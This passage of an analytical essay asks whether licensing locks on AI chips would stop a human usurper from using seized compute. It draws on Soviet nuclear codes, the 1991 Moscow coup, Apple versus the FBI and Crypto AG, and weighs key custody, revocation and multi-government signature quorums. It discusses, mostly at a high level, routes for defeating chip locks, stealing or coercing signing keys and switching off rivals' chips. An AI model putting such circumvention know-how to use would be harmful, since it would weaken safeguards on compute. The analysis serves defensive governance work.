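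If licences lasted only half a day, a damaged cable could stop every customer's chips before anyone repaired it. The operator would have to send the blocks' random numbers to the authority by another route. For 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, these numbers come to about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A courier could probably take it to the authority and return with the licences within a day or two, if the operator and the authority were in the same country. Licences lasting about two days would therefore cover most network failures. Longer licences would mainly protect owners who hadn't arranged a courier.

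Even a two-day licence would keep captured chips running for most of a coup as short as the one in Moscow. A half-day licence would run out on the first day, but honest owners would bear the burden of the shorter licence every year, even without a coup. No licence length protects owners from a power cut, which resets every chip.

### Warheads without their codes

The best evidence on equipment that is locked when captured comes from nuclear weapons. American ones have permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without the right code, so that soldiers or thieves who have a weapon can't use it without authorisation. Historians use the same name for similar Soviet devices.

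When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left more than 4,500 nuclear weapons in Ukraine, the world's third-largest arsenal. The weapons were on Ukrainian territory, but the codes were in Moscow. A usurper might be in the same position, although Ukraine was not one; it was a new state that regarded itself as one of the Soviet Union's legal heirs.

Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, describes a missile control system that couldn't easily be divided. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, and the commander of the former Soviet republics' joint forces held the authority to launch, and underground cables linked the missiles to Moscow. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, wanted a "blocking button" to veto a launch. In April 1992, the head of a Ukrainian company that designed missile guidance systems confirmed that Ukraine couldn't add one without Russia's agreement.

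Kravchuk settled for an exchange of codes with the general who commanded the missile army in Ukraine. According to Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, no technical mechanism seems to have enforced this arrangement. If Moscow had ordered a launch, Kravchuk's veto would have depended on the general's willingness to call him.

*The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) reports conflicting accounts of who guarded the stored warheads. In autumn 1993 Ukrainian officials told American diplomats, including Pifer, that Ukrainian personnel alone ran the storage sites. Retired Russian officers later confirmed this to Pifer and explained that they had trusted their former colleagues. Budjeryn's book suggests that a directorate of the Russian defence ministry controlled the sites. According to the book, the senior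 missile commanders swore their oath to Ukraine in February 1994, but the officials said that all the relevant troops had sworn it in 1992.

Sinovets doubts that the short-range battlefield weapons had coded locks, because a Russian general responsible for warheads said that the country's nuclear forces weren't fully equipped with such locks until 1993. Uncertainty about the locks would explain why Moscow was so anxious to get these weapons back. When Ukraine briefly suspended their removal in early 1992, Russian officials threatened that the remaining ones might be destroyed where they were. The last of them had left by that summer.

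### How long the codes might have held

Sinovets and Budjeryn cite estimates that Ukraine would have needed 6 to 18 months to gain launch control. Time magazine reported that senior Russian officers thought breaking the codes would take six months to a year, and that they said Ukraine was most interested in its roughly 500 air-launched cruise missiles and bombs. The officers had a motive to make the danger sound urgent, since Russia wanted other countries to press Ukraine to disarm. Sinovets and Budjeryn add that it is hard to tell whether reports of Ukrainian interference with the control system in 1993 were genuine or deliberate Russian alarms.

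Sinovets and Budjeryn quote Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, dismissing the cruise missiles' locks as "just gimmicks designed to buy time". Blair (1993) nevertheless judged that Russia had firm operational control of the arsenal in Ukraine, but thought that extreme pressure might drive Ukraine to seek control of its own.

The estimates are short partly because Ukraine had helped build the system. Its factories had made one of the two types of long-range missile on its territory, as well as guidance systems and some of the devices that blocked unauthorised access. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the know-how Ukraine gained from this work was a more important asset than the weapons.

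Kazakhstan inherited more than a thousand warheads on long-range missiles but had no missile industry. Most of the officers there were Slavs, and the new government couldn't count on their loyalty. Budjeryn concludes that seizing and retargeting the missiles would have been nearly impossible. How long a lock holds therefore depends on who captures the equipment, and a chip designer's home government might defeat a chip lock much sooner than a foreign buyer could.

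Guest (2022), in *Would Russia have invaded Ukraine if Soviet nuclear weapons had remained on Ukrainian soil?*, is more sceptical and considers independent Ukrainian control unlikely. Guest points out that Ukraine lacked the facilities to maintain the warheads, which were already eight years into a permitted life of about twelve. This is a good argument that Ukraine couldn't have kept a working arsenal for decades, but a weaker one that it couldn't have launched a weapon in 1993.

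Launch control wouldn't have been enough, either. The Ukrainian-built SS-24s had a minimum range of 2,700 kilometres, so they couldn't threaten European Russia. The older SS-19s could have reached Moscow, but they used toxic fuel and their service life was due to end in 1998.

### Why Ukraine didn't try

In mid-1993 Ukraine's space agency studied what an independent arsenal would require, including a new guidance system and factories for enriching uranium and making warheads. It put the cost at about $3 billion, according to its former director. Ukrainian diplomats expected sanctions and isolation, and Russia supplied the fuel for the reactors that produced about 30% of the country's energy. Kravchuk later said nobody had seriously considered taking control of the weapons, and the former chief of the general staff said the military never received orders to plan for it.

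Sinovets and Budjeryn think cost and technology can't fully explain this, since poorer or less capable countries have built nuclear weapons under similar pressure. They argue that Ukraine's leaders mostly didn't think of the warheads as a deterrent. The leaders wanted to leave Moscow's military system and used their claim to own the weapons to bargain for compensation and security promises. Much of the evidence comes from interviews given decades later, and many documents remain classified, so the politicians may have been more tempted than they remember.

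Ukraine agreed to give up the remaining warheads in January 1994, about 25 months after it became independent. The last shipment left in May 1996, about 53 months after independence, which is almost three times the longest published estimate for gaining control of the warheads. If Ukraine had started work on the locks as soon as it became independent, it might well have defeated them before it reached the agreement.

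The case is therefore weak evidence that a coded lock can keep out a capable state, because no government is known to have made a determined attempt to break these locks. It's better evidence that a delay can be valuable when the people holding the equipment would accept a substitute such as reactor fuel, though a usurper might not accept one.

### Three times to compare

Captured chips keep working until their licence expires. If the usurper no longer needs them by then, the keyholders are irrelevant. Otherwise the usurper must either defeat the lock, doing without the chips while they are locked, or find someone to sign a new licence.

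The table's figure of one year to defeat a chip lock is an assumption, taken from the earlier example of a hundred ion-beam machines unlocking 10,000 chips.

| Situation | Remaining licence | Time to defeat the lock | Time the usurper needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short coup | 7 days | 1 year | 3 days | The chips run throughout |
| Short coup | 12 hours | 1 year | 3 days | The chips stop on the first day |
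| Short coup, with a flaw found beforehand | 12 hours | 0 | 3 days | The chips run throughout |
| Long rule | 7 days | 1 year | 5 years | The chips stop for about 51 weeks |

The time needed to defeat the lock runs from when somebody starts work on it, which may be long before the seizure. A company that owns thousands of chips can experiment on a few without alarming anyone. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the tamper resistance of firmware licensing as low, so a plotter with a year to prepare might well know of a flaw before the seizure. Locks built into the chip should take longer to defeat.

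A 51-week gap might not ruin someone who already controls the army and the police. It would matter much more to a usurper who relied on AI to replace them, because the replacements would all stop working in the second week. That usurper would have to recruit people to do the work or get a licence.

Most of the differences between chips and warheads make locks more effective on chips. A chip lock only has to make unlocking slow, because one usable AI chip changes almost nothing, while one usable warhead could change a war. At the rate assumed in the table, the usurper would regain the use of about 27 chips a day. A warhead can also be valuable while it's locked, because other countries can't be sure it will stay locked. Ukraine obtained fuel and security assurances for weapons it couldn't launch. A locked chip can't do the work of a soldier or an official, and by the time someone unlocks it,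 rivals may have better ones.

Unlike a warhead, captured chips can help a usurper break their own lock. The usurper can use them for the rest of their licence to search for a flaw in the lock. If the search finds one that every chip shares, a week's licence becomes permanent. A half-day licence would leave much less time to search, but on the earlier figures the chips could still do the equivalent of about 600 years of one person's work.

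## Taking control of the authority that issues keys

Someone who runs the issuing authority can obtain licences without breaking its security, because the staff sign them as part of their jobs. The custodians come in on the usual day, the hardware security module (HSM) works as it should, and the chips accept the licences. The licences are equally valid whether the person giving the orders was elected, was appointed or took over with soldiers.

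### Who would sign the licences

Proposals for chip licensing describe the circuits in much more detail than the organisation that would sign the licences. O'Gara and colleagues mention AI developers and governments as possible signers, acting under company policy or national regulation. If an AI company licensed its own chips, the head of the company would already control the licensing authority, so the lock would be useful mainly against thieves.

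The chip maker could also do it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, advises against letting makers decide who gets a licence, because they have a conflict of interest. For example, a maker might approve a doubtful customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. Petrie proposes that a regulator approve and sign the licences, and that the maker's servers only deliver them.

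In the United States that regulator would probably be part of the Commerce Department, which already runs the export controls on chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a version of the Chip Security Act under which the Commerce and Defense departments, both of which answer to the president, would lead on further mechanisms, such as throttling a chip's performance. The government could make these mechanisms compulsory within two years.

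Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider chips that need a licence from the government of the country where they are meant to operate. This could help against smuggling, because that government could refuse licences for chips that had gone missing. But it's about the worst arrangement for preventing a domestic coup, since a head of state who planned one would control the licences for the chips meant to operate in their own country.

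*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes chips whose rules could be set by a range of parties, from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. The chips could also be designed to stop working unless the owner installed a firmware update about every three months. Whoever signs the updates would then have much the same power as someone who signs licences.

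If issuing keys required signatures from a quorum of governments, no head of state could command the others to sign. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey, rates the idea as speculative and reports that nobody has built a prototype. It's still unclear who would choose the signatories, or what would happen if one of them didn't answer. A treaty body with its own staff would also need a building, which the host country's police could enter.

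*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes letting a large electorate decide whether an AI system gets a signed licence to run. People affected by the system vote by spending units of a special currency for or against it. To favour broad support over wealth, the scheme adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares each total. Five supporters who spend 4 units each score (5 × 2)² = 100, while a single opponent who spends 36 units scores 36, so the system can run.

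If that opponent could register as four people who spend 9 units each, the score would be (4 × 3)² = 144, and the system would stop. The scheme assumes that someone else has already checked that every voter is a different person. A government that kept the register could invent voters, and whoever held the private key could ignore the vote. Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic or irreversible harm from the scheme's scope, which presumably rules out using it against coups.

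| Issuing authority | Does a company head command it? | Does a head of state command it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI company that licenses its own chips | Yes, at that company | No, but the law may allow orders to it |
| Chip maker | Only the maker's own head | No, but the law may allow orders to it |
| National regulator | No | Yes, if its officials obey |
| Treaty body | No | No, but the host country's police can reach it |
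| Several governments with a key each | No | One key |
| Electorate | No | Perhaps, through the register or the private key |

### Three briefcases in Moscow

In August 1991 some of the people who controlled the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons tried to overthrow its president, Mikhail Gorbachev. The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the head of the KGB led the coup, according to *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later* (Savranskaya, 2011). They held Gorbachev under house arrest at his holiday home in Crimea.

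Three officers who looked after Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase were in a flat 100 metres away. At 4.32 p.m. on 18 August their television went dead and they lost contact with Gorbachev and Moscow, according to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*. A KGB general ordered them to stay put and keep quiet. The briefcase was useless until Gorbachev returned to Moscow early on 22 August.

The briefcase contained codes for authorising a nuclear strike. Yazov had an identical one, as did Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, so the plotters had a briefcase from the start. Losing the president's caused little alarm. The duty officer in Moscow asked someone to look into the fault and went home as usual. The next morning he heard that a landslide had supposedly caused it.

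Moiseyev's role is disputed. The Los Angeles Times article *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991) counted him among the coup's supporters, but the newspaper ran a correction the next day saying that this had not been established and that Gorbachev denied it. Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes while Gorbachev was cut off, making all three briefcases useless. If so, one general was able to lock out both the president and the defence minister. But he had an obvious reason to present himself as the man who had kept the weapons safe.

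Accounts also conflict on how the codes worked. Roald Sagdeyev, a former director of the Soviet space programme, told the Los Angeles Times that the chief of staff could launch by combining Gorbachev's codes with Yazov's. That would have been a 2-of-2 quorum, and Sagdeyev thought the plotters had probably obtained both sets. But Valentin Stepankov, the Russian prosecutor who investigated the coup, concluded from interviews with officers that the generals hadn't needed the president's approval.

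The codes in the briefcases only authorised a strike, so the president still needed the generals to carry it out. Before a missile could fire, somebody had to type separate enabling codes into the control systems, in some cases at the launch site. An analyst who studied the arsenal told The Moscow Times that most of the systems could be enabled without any authorisation, which meant the generals could launch missiles without the president.

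Yazov had tightened protection of these weapons only months earlier. After he declared in November 1990 that they would stay with the Soviet armed forces, his ministry assigned elite units to guard the smaller ones and began reassessing electronic locks, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms*. He also authorised guards to open fire if anyone attacked. These measures were meant to guard against terrorists and breakaway republics, and would have done little to stop Yazov himself, since he had ordered them.

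It's hard to know whether the commanders of the nuclear forces would have obeyed the plotters, because no launch order is known to have reached them. Savranskaya found that key army units in Moscow did disobey. The head of the air force, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, opposed the coup and urged Yazov to call it off. According to some later accounts, he and the heads of the navy and the rocket forces agreed to ignore any nuclear order from the plotters.

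But unlike a tank crew in Moscow, which could see the crowd it might have to fire on, a missile crew would have seen only a code. Some of the newest missiles might have had no crew that could refuse an order. Bruce Blair told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviet Union had designed a system that let its top leaders bypass the chain of command and fire unmanned missiles directly.

A chip licence is more like that remote command than like the codes in the briefcase. The signature enables the chip without anyone there deciding whether to obey it. People can refuse only inside the authority, before the signature exists, or in the data centre that runs the chips.

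### When the government doesn't run the company

In February 2016 an American judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the two attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it accepted only software signed with Apple's private key. The judge therefore told Apple to write a version of the software without that limit and sign it.

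Apple fought the order in court. It estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and The New York Times reported that some of its engineers might refuse or resign. Prosecutors replied that Apple could hand over its source code and private key instead, which would spare its programmers the work. The day before the main hearing, the government announced that an outside party had offered another way to get into the phone. A week later the government had the data and dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether it could make Apple sign the software.

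The prosecutors cited a case from 2013 when they suggested that Apple hand over the key. The FBI had been investigating a customer of Lavabit, a small secure email service, and court papers later revealed that the customer was Edward Snowden. A court ordered Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, to surrender private keys that protected the traffic of about 400,000 users. Levison first supplied them on paper, in type so small that the FBI called it illegible. The judge then fined him $5,000 a day until he handed over a usable copy, which he did after two days. He closed the service the next day.

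Levison couldn't keep the keys from the FBI, but he made them much less useful by closing the service. The head of a licensing authority could try something similar by destroying every copy of the private key, so that captured chips would stop working when their licences ran out. The backups that Petrie recommends would make this difficult. If officials wiped the HSMs in protest, a usurper could still use the backups.

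Governments can also buy the company. Crypto AG, a Swiss firm, sold cipher machines to more than 100 countries. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought it, and they had many of its machines weakened so they could read customers' messages. The Germans sold their share in 1993, but the CIA kept its own until 2018. The Washington Post and two broadcasters, ZDF and SRF, revealed the arrangement in 2020.

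Few of the company's employees knew who owned it. Hans Bühler, a salesman, did not, but Iran arrested him in 1992 and held him for nine months as a suspected spy. Engineers were harder to deceive, and one of them, Peter Frutiger, apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission. The chief executive fired him in 1977, after the Americans complained that they could no longer read Syrian messages.

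Apple's engineers would have known that they were helping to break into a phone, so they could have refused. Most people at Crypto AG did ordinary work without knowing who really owned the company. A usurper who secretly controlled a chip maker or a licensing contractor might need only a few people who knew the plan, though a good engineer could discover the plan.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

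In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic began a public dispute over the use of Anthropic's model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. It refused on 26 February.

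Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports, based on a court's account, that Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk on 3 March and that three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Two courts have since disagreed about the government's actions, which relied on two different laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She said the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, which didn't fit a genuine fear of sabotage. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, as reported in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain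 risk* (2026). The dissenting judge argued that the law doesn't treat a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply-chain risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

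This was a dispute over contract terms, and the Pentagon didn't seize anything. But it shows that a company can refuse a government and survive, at least when the government can buy from another supplier. A licensing authority would have no competitors, so a government that needed its signatures would have a stronger motive to force it to sign.

Lin's ruling also came almost six months after Hegseth's declaration. Judges can issue emergency orders much faster than that, but a captured data centre with a one-week licence might finish its work before an ordinary lawsuit had properly begun. A usurper might also ignore the judge's order.

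### How many people have to know

The easiest plan is to keep using licences granted for ordinary work. In one of Petrie's firmware variants, the regulator's key could sign requests immediately if they came from chips on an approved list, so nobody at the authority would have to help. An official would have to add any further chips to the list, but could believe the application was routine.

Removing restrictions from the firmware would be harder to disguise. Apple's estimate of six to ten employees is a reasonable guide to how many people the job would take, although an AI system that can write the software would reduce that number. Those people would know what they were removing but not necessarily why, and a decree about a national emergency could persuade them that the work was lawful.

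Suppose a job needs eight skilled employees, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all eight agree is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. But a director with 40 qualified employees needs only eight of them to agree, and the chance of that is about 56% even if each has an 80% chance of refusing. By then up to 32 others would have refused, and any of them could call a journalist. These percentages are invented, but they suggest that people who refuse do more to prevent a seizure by exposing it than by withholding their work, unless their skills are rare.

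Refusal is much more powerful if the chips stop working unless their licences are renewed and people approve every renewal. An official who disapproves then only has to stay at home, whereas if software handles the renewals, the official has to go in and switch it off against orders.

Mass resignation could still stop an authority, because somebody has to repair the servers and replace broken HSMs, but it would probably take weeks to have much effect. A head of state who needed the chips for only three days might not have to replace anyone. One who expected to rule for years would have to replace the staff, and the replacements would count as additional recruits if they knew what they were joining.

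### Switching off everyone else's chips

A usurper who controls the authority can also refuse to renew other people's licences. Suppose a country has a million licensed AI chips, and the usurper has 100,000 of them. Without licensing, other people's chips would outnumber the usurper's nine to one. But if each licence lasted at most a week and the authority stopped renewing the other 900,000, the usurper would have the only working chips within a week.

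Shutting down rivals' chips by force could mean sending people to dozens of data centres. With licensing, one official could do it by removing the other owners from a list, perhaps believing that they had broken the rules. Licensing can therefore reduce the number of people a usurper needs to recruit, even though it is meant to make a takeover harder.

People who favour these locks recognise the danger. Petrie and colleagues concede that a global system for controlling AI chips would have "significant potential for abuse". Aarne and Petrie warn that licences for individual chips would give a government substantially more power over the chips' users. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disabling because it would give whoever controlled it leverage over all the others.

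Armed forces would probably object too. In its September ruling against Anthropic, a federal court accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a supplier might alter its model to block military uses (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A military with that fear would be unlikely to want its chips to depend on a civilian regulator's signature, and might demand an exemption. Any officer planning a coup could then use the exempt chips.

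One way to protect rivals is to accept a licence from any one of several major states, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. Nobody could then disable an owner's chips unless all of those states refused to license them. But a usurper who ruled any one of the states could license every chip in the plot. If a chip needs signatures from *m* out of *n* governments, it takes *m* governments to run it and *n* − *m* + 1 to block it. With five governments, the numbers are:

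| Signatures a chip needs | Governments needed to run the usurper's chips | Governments needed to switch off a rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

A head of state who controls one of the five can act alone to run any chip under the first rule and to switch off any chip under the last. The middle rule is the only one that always requires help from abroad, because either action needs two other governments.

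A government can also exploit its veto if the same governments must approve updates to the chips' rules. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a flaw in the chips and then refuses to sign the update that would fix it. That state would be free of the rules while everyone else still had to follow them.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that chips could always allow some basic uses, such as work on small clusters or running a model that an authority has already approved as safe. Rivals could then keep some of their AI whatever the authority did. But the usurper could too, and would probably want to run an existing model anyway.

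A less precise lock would be harder to turn against a particular rival. For example, if chips worked only within a certain distance of an approved server, the server's owner could shut down all the chips in an area but not just one company's. A usurper whose data centre was next door to a rival's would have to switch off both, though one with chips in another region could shut down the rival's without losing its own.

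## Revocation and other ways to make willing people necessary

A seized key is useful only while machines accept it, and revocation makes them reject it. Revocation can defeat even a usurper who controls the custodians, the device and the building, as long as someone out of the usurper's reach decides which keys the machines accept.

In 2019, the government of Kazakhstan told people to install a root certificate that would let it read their encrypted web traffic. The state had its own key, so it didn't need to steal one, but Google and Mozilla changed their browsers to reject the certificate even if a user had installed it, according to VentureBeat's *Google and Mozilla block Kazakhstan root CA certificate from Chrome and Firefox*.

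The block came after the interception had ended. EFF, an American digital rights group, reported that the government had already announced a halt and that outside monitoring suggested it had switched the system off after the first week of August. The block stopped the government from resuming with the same certificate. But a new certificate takes moments to make, and in December 2020 Mozilla (2020) announced another block together with Apple, Google and Microsoft.

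Outsiders could see the interception, and the browser makers could act without permission from anyone in Kazakhstan. The government couldn't dismiss them. To keep the certificate working for everyone, the government would have needed help from all four companies, because winning over one would have kept it working only for that company's users. DigiNotar's removal relied on the same independence. Revocation is much slower when thousands of operators have to update first, as with the internet's root key.

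Revocation is harder with captured chips than with browsers. A browser's users normally want it to reject a forged certificate, but a usurper wants captured chips to accept a forged licence and controls every message that reaches them. The authority can still refuse to renew the licences, which Petrie and colleagues consider the only reliable off-switch, but that fails if the usurper has stolen the licence-signing key.

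### A key in silicon or a key in firmware

Petrie's design fixes the authority's public key in the circuit, so even a usurper who controls the chip maker can't make existing chips accept a different key. But the authority can't cancel a stolen private key either. It could only put a new key in new chips, and the usurper would keep the old ones. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take about four years to spread widely once chip firms had developed them, and a replacement key might well take as long.

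If the public key is in the firmware instead, the authority can replace the key with a firmware update. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a way to make owners install updates. Each licence states the oldest firmware version the chip may use, and a chip running older firmware stops working. A thief who has the licence-signing key can get around this by issuing licences that still allow the old firmware.

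Firmware that expires after about three months would close this gap, and Aarne and Petrie suggest only one month at first, while engineers are still finding bugs. If a different key signed the firmware, someone who had stolen only the licence-signing key would then lose the chips within three months. But the firmware-signing key would become the better target, because whoever has it can remove the lock. *Technical Options* notes that an update can also change who may approve later updates. One forged update could therefore permanently shut the rightful signers out of the captured chips.

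A chip could require both kinds of key, one fixed in the circuit and one that firmware can change. The thief would need both, and the authority could still replace the changeable one. However, losing either key would stop the chips, and the authority could never replace the fixed one.

Separate keys for batches of chips would protect a captured data centre much better if the maker mixed the batches. With 20 batches spread evenly over a site of 100,000 chips, one stolen key unlocks 5,000, and the usurper needs ten keys to run half the site. Aarne and Petrie recommend random assortments for a related reason, to stop anyone from buying up a batch they have secretly tampered with. Mixing also helps if the authority loses a key, because every owner then loses 5% of their chips instead of some owners losing all of theirs.

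The authority would also have to store the keys in separate places. Twenty places with seven custodians each would require 140 custodians. In Petrie's design, each batch of chips would need a slightly different circuit, which would increase manufacturing costs.

### Shares and signatures in several countries

Spreading the shares of a key across several countries protects it only if the shares stay apart while the holders sign. Shamir's scheme brings them together, because a device has to rebuild the key to sign. Threshold signatures avoid this because each holder's device uses its own share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into a complete one without anyone assembling the key.

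Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) report in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* that these schemes typically involve three to ten participants, and that signing with an older form of secret sharing became far too slow beyond about 16 participants. That limit is no obstacle for a quorum of three to seven people.

A usurper's police could then arrest only the holders at home and seize only their devices. Hackers could still attack the devices abroad, and one false application could still deceive all the holders. Who appoints the holders also matters, because a government that appoints all seven can choose friends who live abroad. Chandra and colleagues argue that whoever holds the licence-signing key is the governing authority, and that the choice of keyholders is therefore much more than an implementation detail.

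Giving each government its own key removes this power of appointment, but makes outages more likely if too many governments have to sign. Suppose each of five governments is independently unable to sign 2% of the time (an invented figure). A rule requiring three signatures would fail for about 40 minutes a year, one requiring four for about 34 hours, and one requiring all five for about 35 days. Chips would keep running through most of these outages if their licences lasted a few days, but a deliberate refusal could last much longer.

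Aarne and Petrie favour requiring unanimity among a small group of major states to change the chips' rules. Otherwise a majority could, for example, slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses. But if the governments couldn't agree on the next update before the current version expired, every chip would lock. The paper therefore suggests that a smaller number of governments could extend the current version.

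The number of signatures required for an extension can't be too small. If one is enough, a head of state can publicly sign a strict new update and secretly extend the old rules for the chips at home. Requiring a majority prevents this, but if the group consists of only three blocs, any two can threaten to let the third's chips lock. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each government's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research. The device would have to be secure against the government that owns the building it is in.

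A state that can manufacture AI chips can also leave the system by making chips without locks. That takes time, and the other states may notice in advance, so it is more of a problem over years than during a coup.

### Delays and witnesses

A compulsory delay doesn't close any route to a key. It only gives somebody outside the usurper's reach time to cancel a signature.

The chip has to enforce the delay. If the hardware security module (HSM) enforces it instead, a thief who has copied the key can skip the wait. The chip also can't rely on a date in the licence, because the thief can write an earlier one.

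Syta and colleagues designed a scheme called CoSi that could prevent this backdating. A device accepts a statement from an authority only if enough independent witnesses have also seen and signed it. For web certificates, the witnesses might be hundreds of other issuers. In tests, more than 8,000 witnesses signed within about two seconds, and their combined signature was typically under 100 bytes. A device can check this signature offline, so a usurper can't avoid the check by disconnecting the device. If the witnesses recorded when they first saw each licence, and the chip had a clock that its owner couldn't reset, a thief couldn't pass off a new licence as two days old.

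Honest owners could plan for a two-day delay by requesting each licence two days early. But under Petrie's design, chips need new licences after a power cut, so each unexpected cut would stop work for two days. A delay is easier to justify for firmware, which changes less often, although it would hold up urgent security fixes.

CoSi's main purpose is to expose secret signatures. The web already has public logs of certificates, but Syta and colleagues point out that an attacker could defeat them by stealing or coercing signatures from one issuer and two log servers. With thousands of witnesses in many countries, it would be very hard to keep a licence secret. That would help against a company head whose plan depends on the regulator not finding out, but not against a usurper who doesn't mind being seen. ICANN's public ceremonies have the same limitation.

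If the witnesses sign whatever they have recorded, such a usurper does not have to recruit any more people. Letting the witnesses refuse would make them an enormous quorum, but they would need a reason to refuse, and a licence for a captured data centre looks much like any other. The list of witnesses is also a trust root. If it is fixed in the chip, nobody can remove a corrupt witness, but if firmware can change it, whoever signs the firmware can fill the list with allies.

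### Destroying keys

A sealed enclosure around an AI chip could disable the chip if its sensors detect tampering, much as an HSM erases its keys when someone opens it. *Technical Options* describes three ways to disable the chip: a surge of voltage, thousands of tiny one-way switches inside it, and a reactive material that burns it. The sensors need a battery so that a thief can't disarm them by disconnecting the power, and the enclosure has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat.

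According to the paper, states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though it gives no estimate of the cost per device. Even a perfect enclosure would not stop a usurper who has valid licences, because they would have no reason to open it.

False alarms are the main drawback for honest owners. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, wanted designers to prioritise a low false-alarm rate. If one enclosure in a thousand gave a false alarm each year (another invented figure), a site with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them. An attacker who could set off the alarms remotely could destroy a rival's whole data centre, so the design in the 2025 report by Petrie and colleagues keeps the tamper response separate from the processor that communicates with the outside.

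Destroying the authority's signing key would be much more drastic. If custodians erased the only copy at the first sign of an attack, everyone's chips would eventually stop, not just the captured ones. With a million chips at an assumed $30,000 each, that would disable $30 billion of equipment, along with every service that depended on it. Many people would hesitate to do that on such limited evidence. Anyone who could credibly threaten to destroy the last copy would also have leverage over every chip owner.

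Backups would prevent such a disaster, but the usurper might capture one. A fallback mode would reduce the damage. In one scheme that Ansari describes, unlicensed chips keep 1% of their performance, so a million chips would still do the work of 10,000, and the usurper's 100,000 would do the work of 1,000. A more permissive fallback would help both honest owners and the usurper. *Technical Options* warns that nobody could fix a flaw in the fallback mode without the users' cooperation.

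Splitting the key is a better answer. If a signature requires three shares out of five, one holder can destroy a share and the other four can still sign. The usurper loses the share at home, while everyone else's chips keep working. A holder might therefore be willing to destroy a share, though a second and third would have to think harder about it.

### Five governments, three signatures

Suppose five governments each hold a key, every licence needs signatures from three of them, and the head of one government captures a domestic data centre with 100,000 chips. Officials at home obey, so the usurper has one signature and needs two from abroad for every renewal.

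The following table gives the number of foreign signatures the usurper needs if they seize the site just after a renewal. It counts one signature per government each time the whole site renews.

| Length of licence | For a three-day coup | For a year in power |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 10 | 1,458 |
| 7 days | 0 | 104 |
| 90 days | 0 | 8 |

With the longer licences, the head of state can finish a short coup without asking anyone abroad for help, but with half-day licences they would have to ask on the first day. Shorter licences don't increase the number of people to recruit, because the same two governments could provide all 1,458 signatures, but they do give those people more chances to refuse.

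Refusal is hard to organise. The usurper needs only two of the four foreign governments, so three must refuse. If their servers renew licences automatically, officials in three capitals have to learn of the takeover, agree that it is a coup, and switch the renewals off. If each government independently has a 60% chance of doing this in time, the chance that at least three do is about 48%. Requiring four signatures would mean two refusals were enough, raising the chance to about 82%, but any two governments could then shut down everyone's chips.

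Requiring people in each government to approve every renewal would be safer. But approving renewals twice a day for decades would be tedious, and tired officials might start approving everything. The officials would also need their own information about the data centre.

The usurper could try to steal the two foreign signatures. If hackers had a 10% chance of gaining use of each foreign key, and the attempts were independent, they would get at least two of the four about 5% of the time. If all the governments had bought the same flawed HSM, the chance would be closer to 10%, because an attack that worked on one would work on all of them.

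A usurper who physically controls the chips does not need the signatures if the current licence outlasts the coup, if the usurper's engineers can defeat the lock, or if the country has enough chips without locks, such as older models or exempt military ones.

Physical control is also enough to switch chips off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. It notes that a facility's operator can cut the power to all its chips from a single point, and counts this as a strength because complete shutdown is a reliable last resort if other controls fail. A head of state with police can use the same shutdown against rivals. The three-signature rule stops one government from withholding a rival's licence, but it doesn't stop that government from cutting off the rival's electricity unless the rival is abroad.

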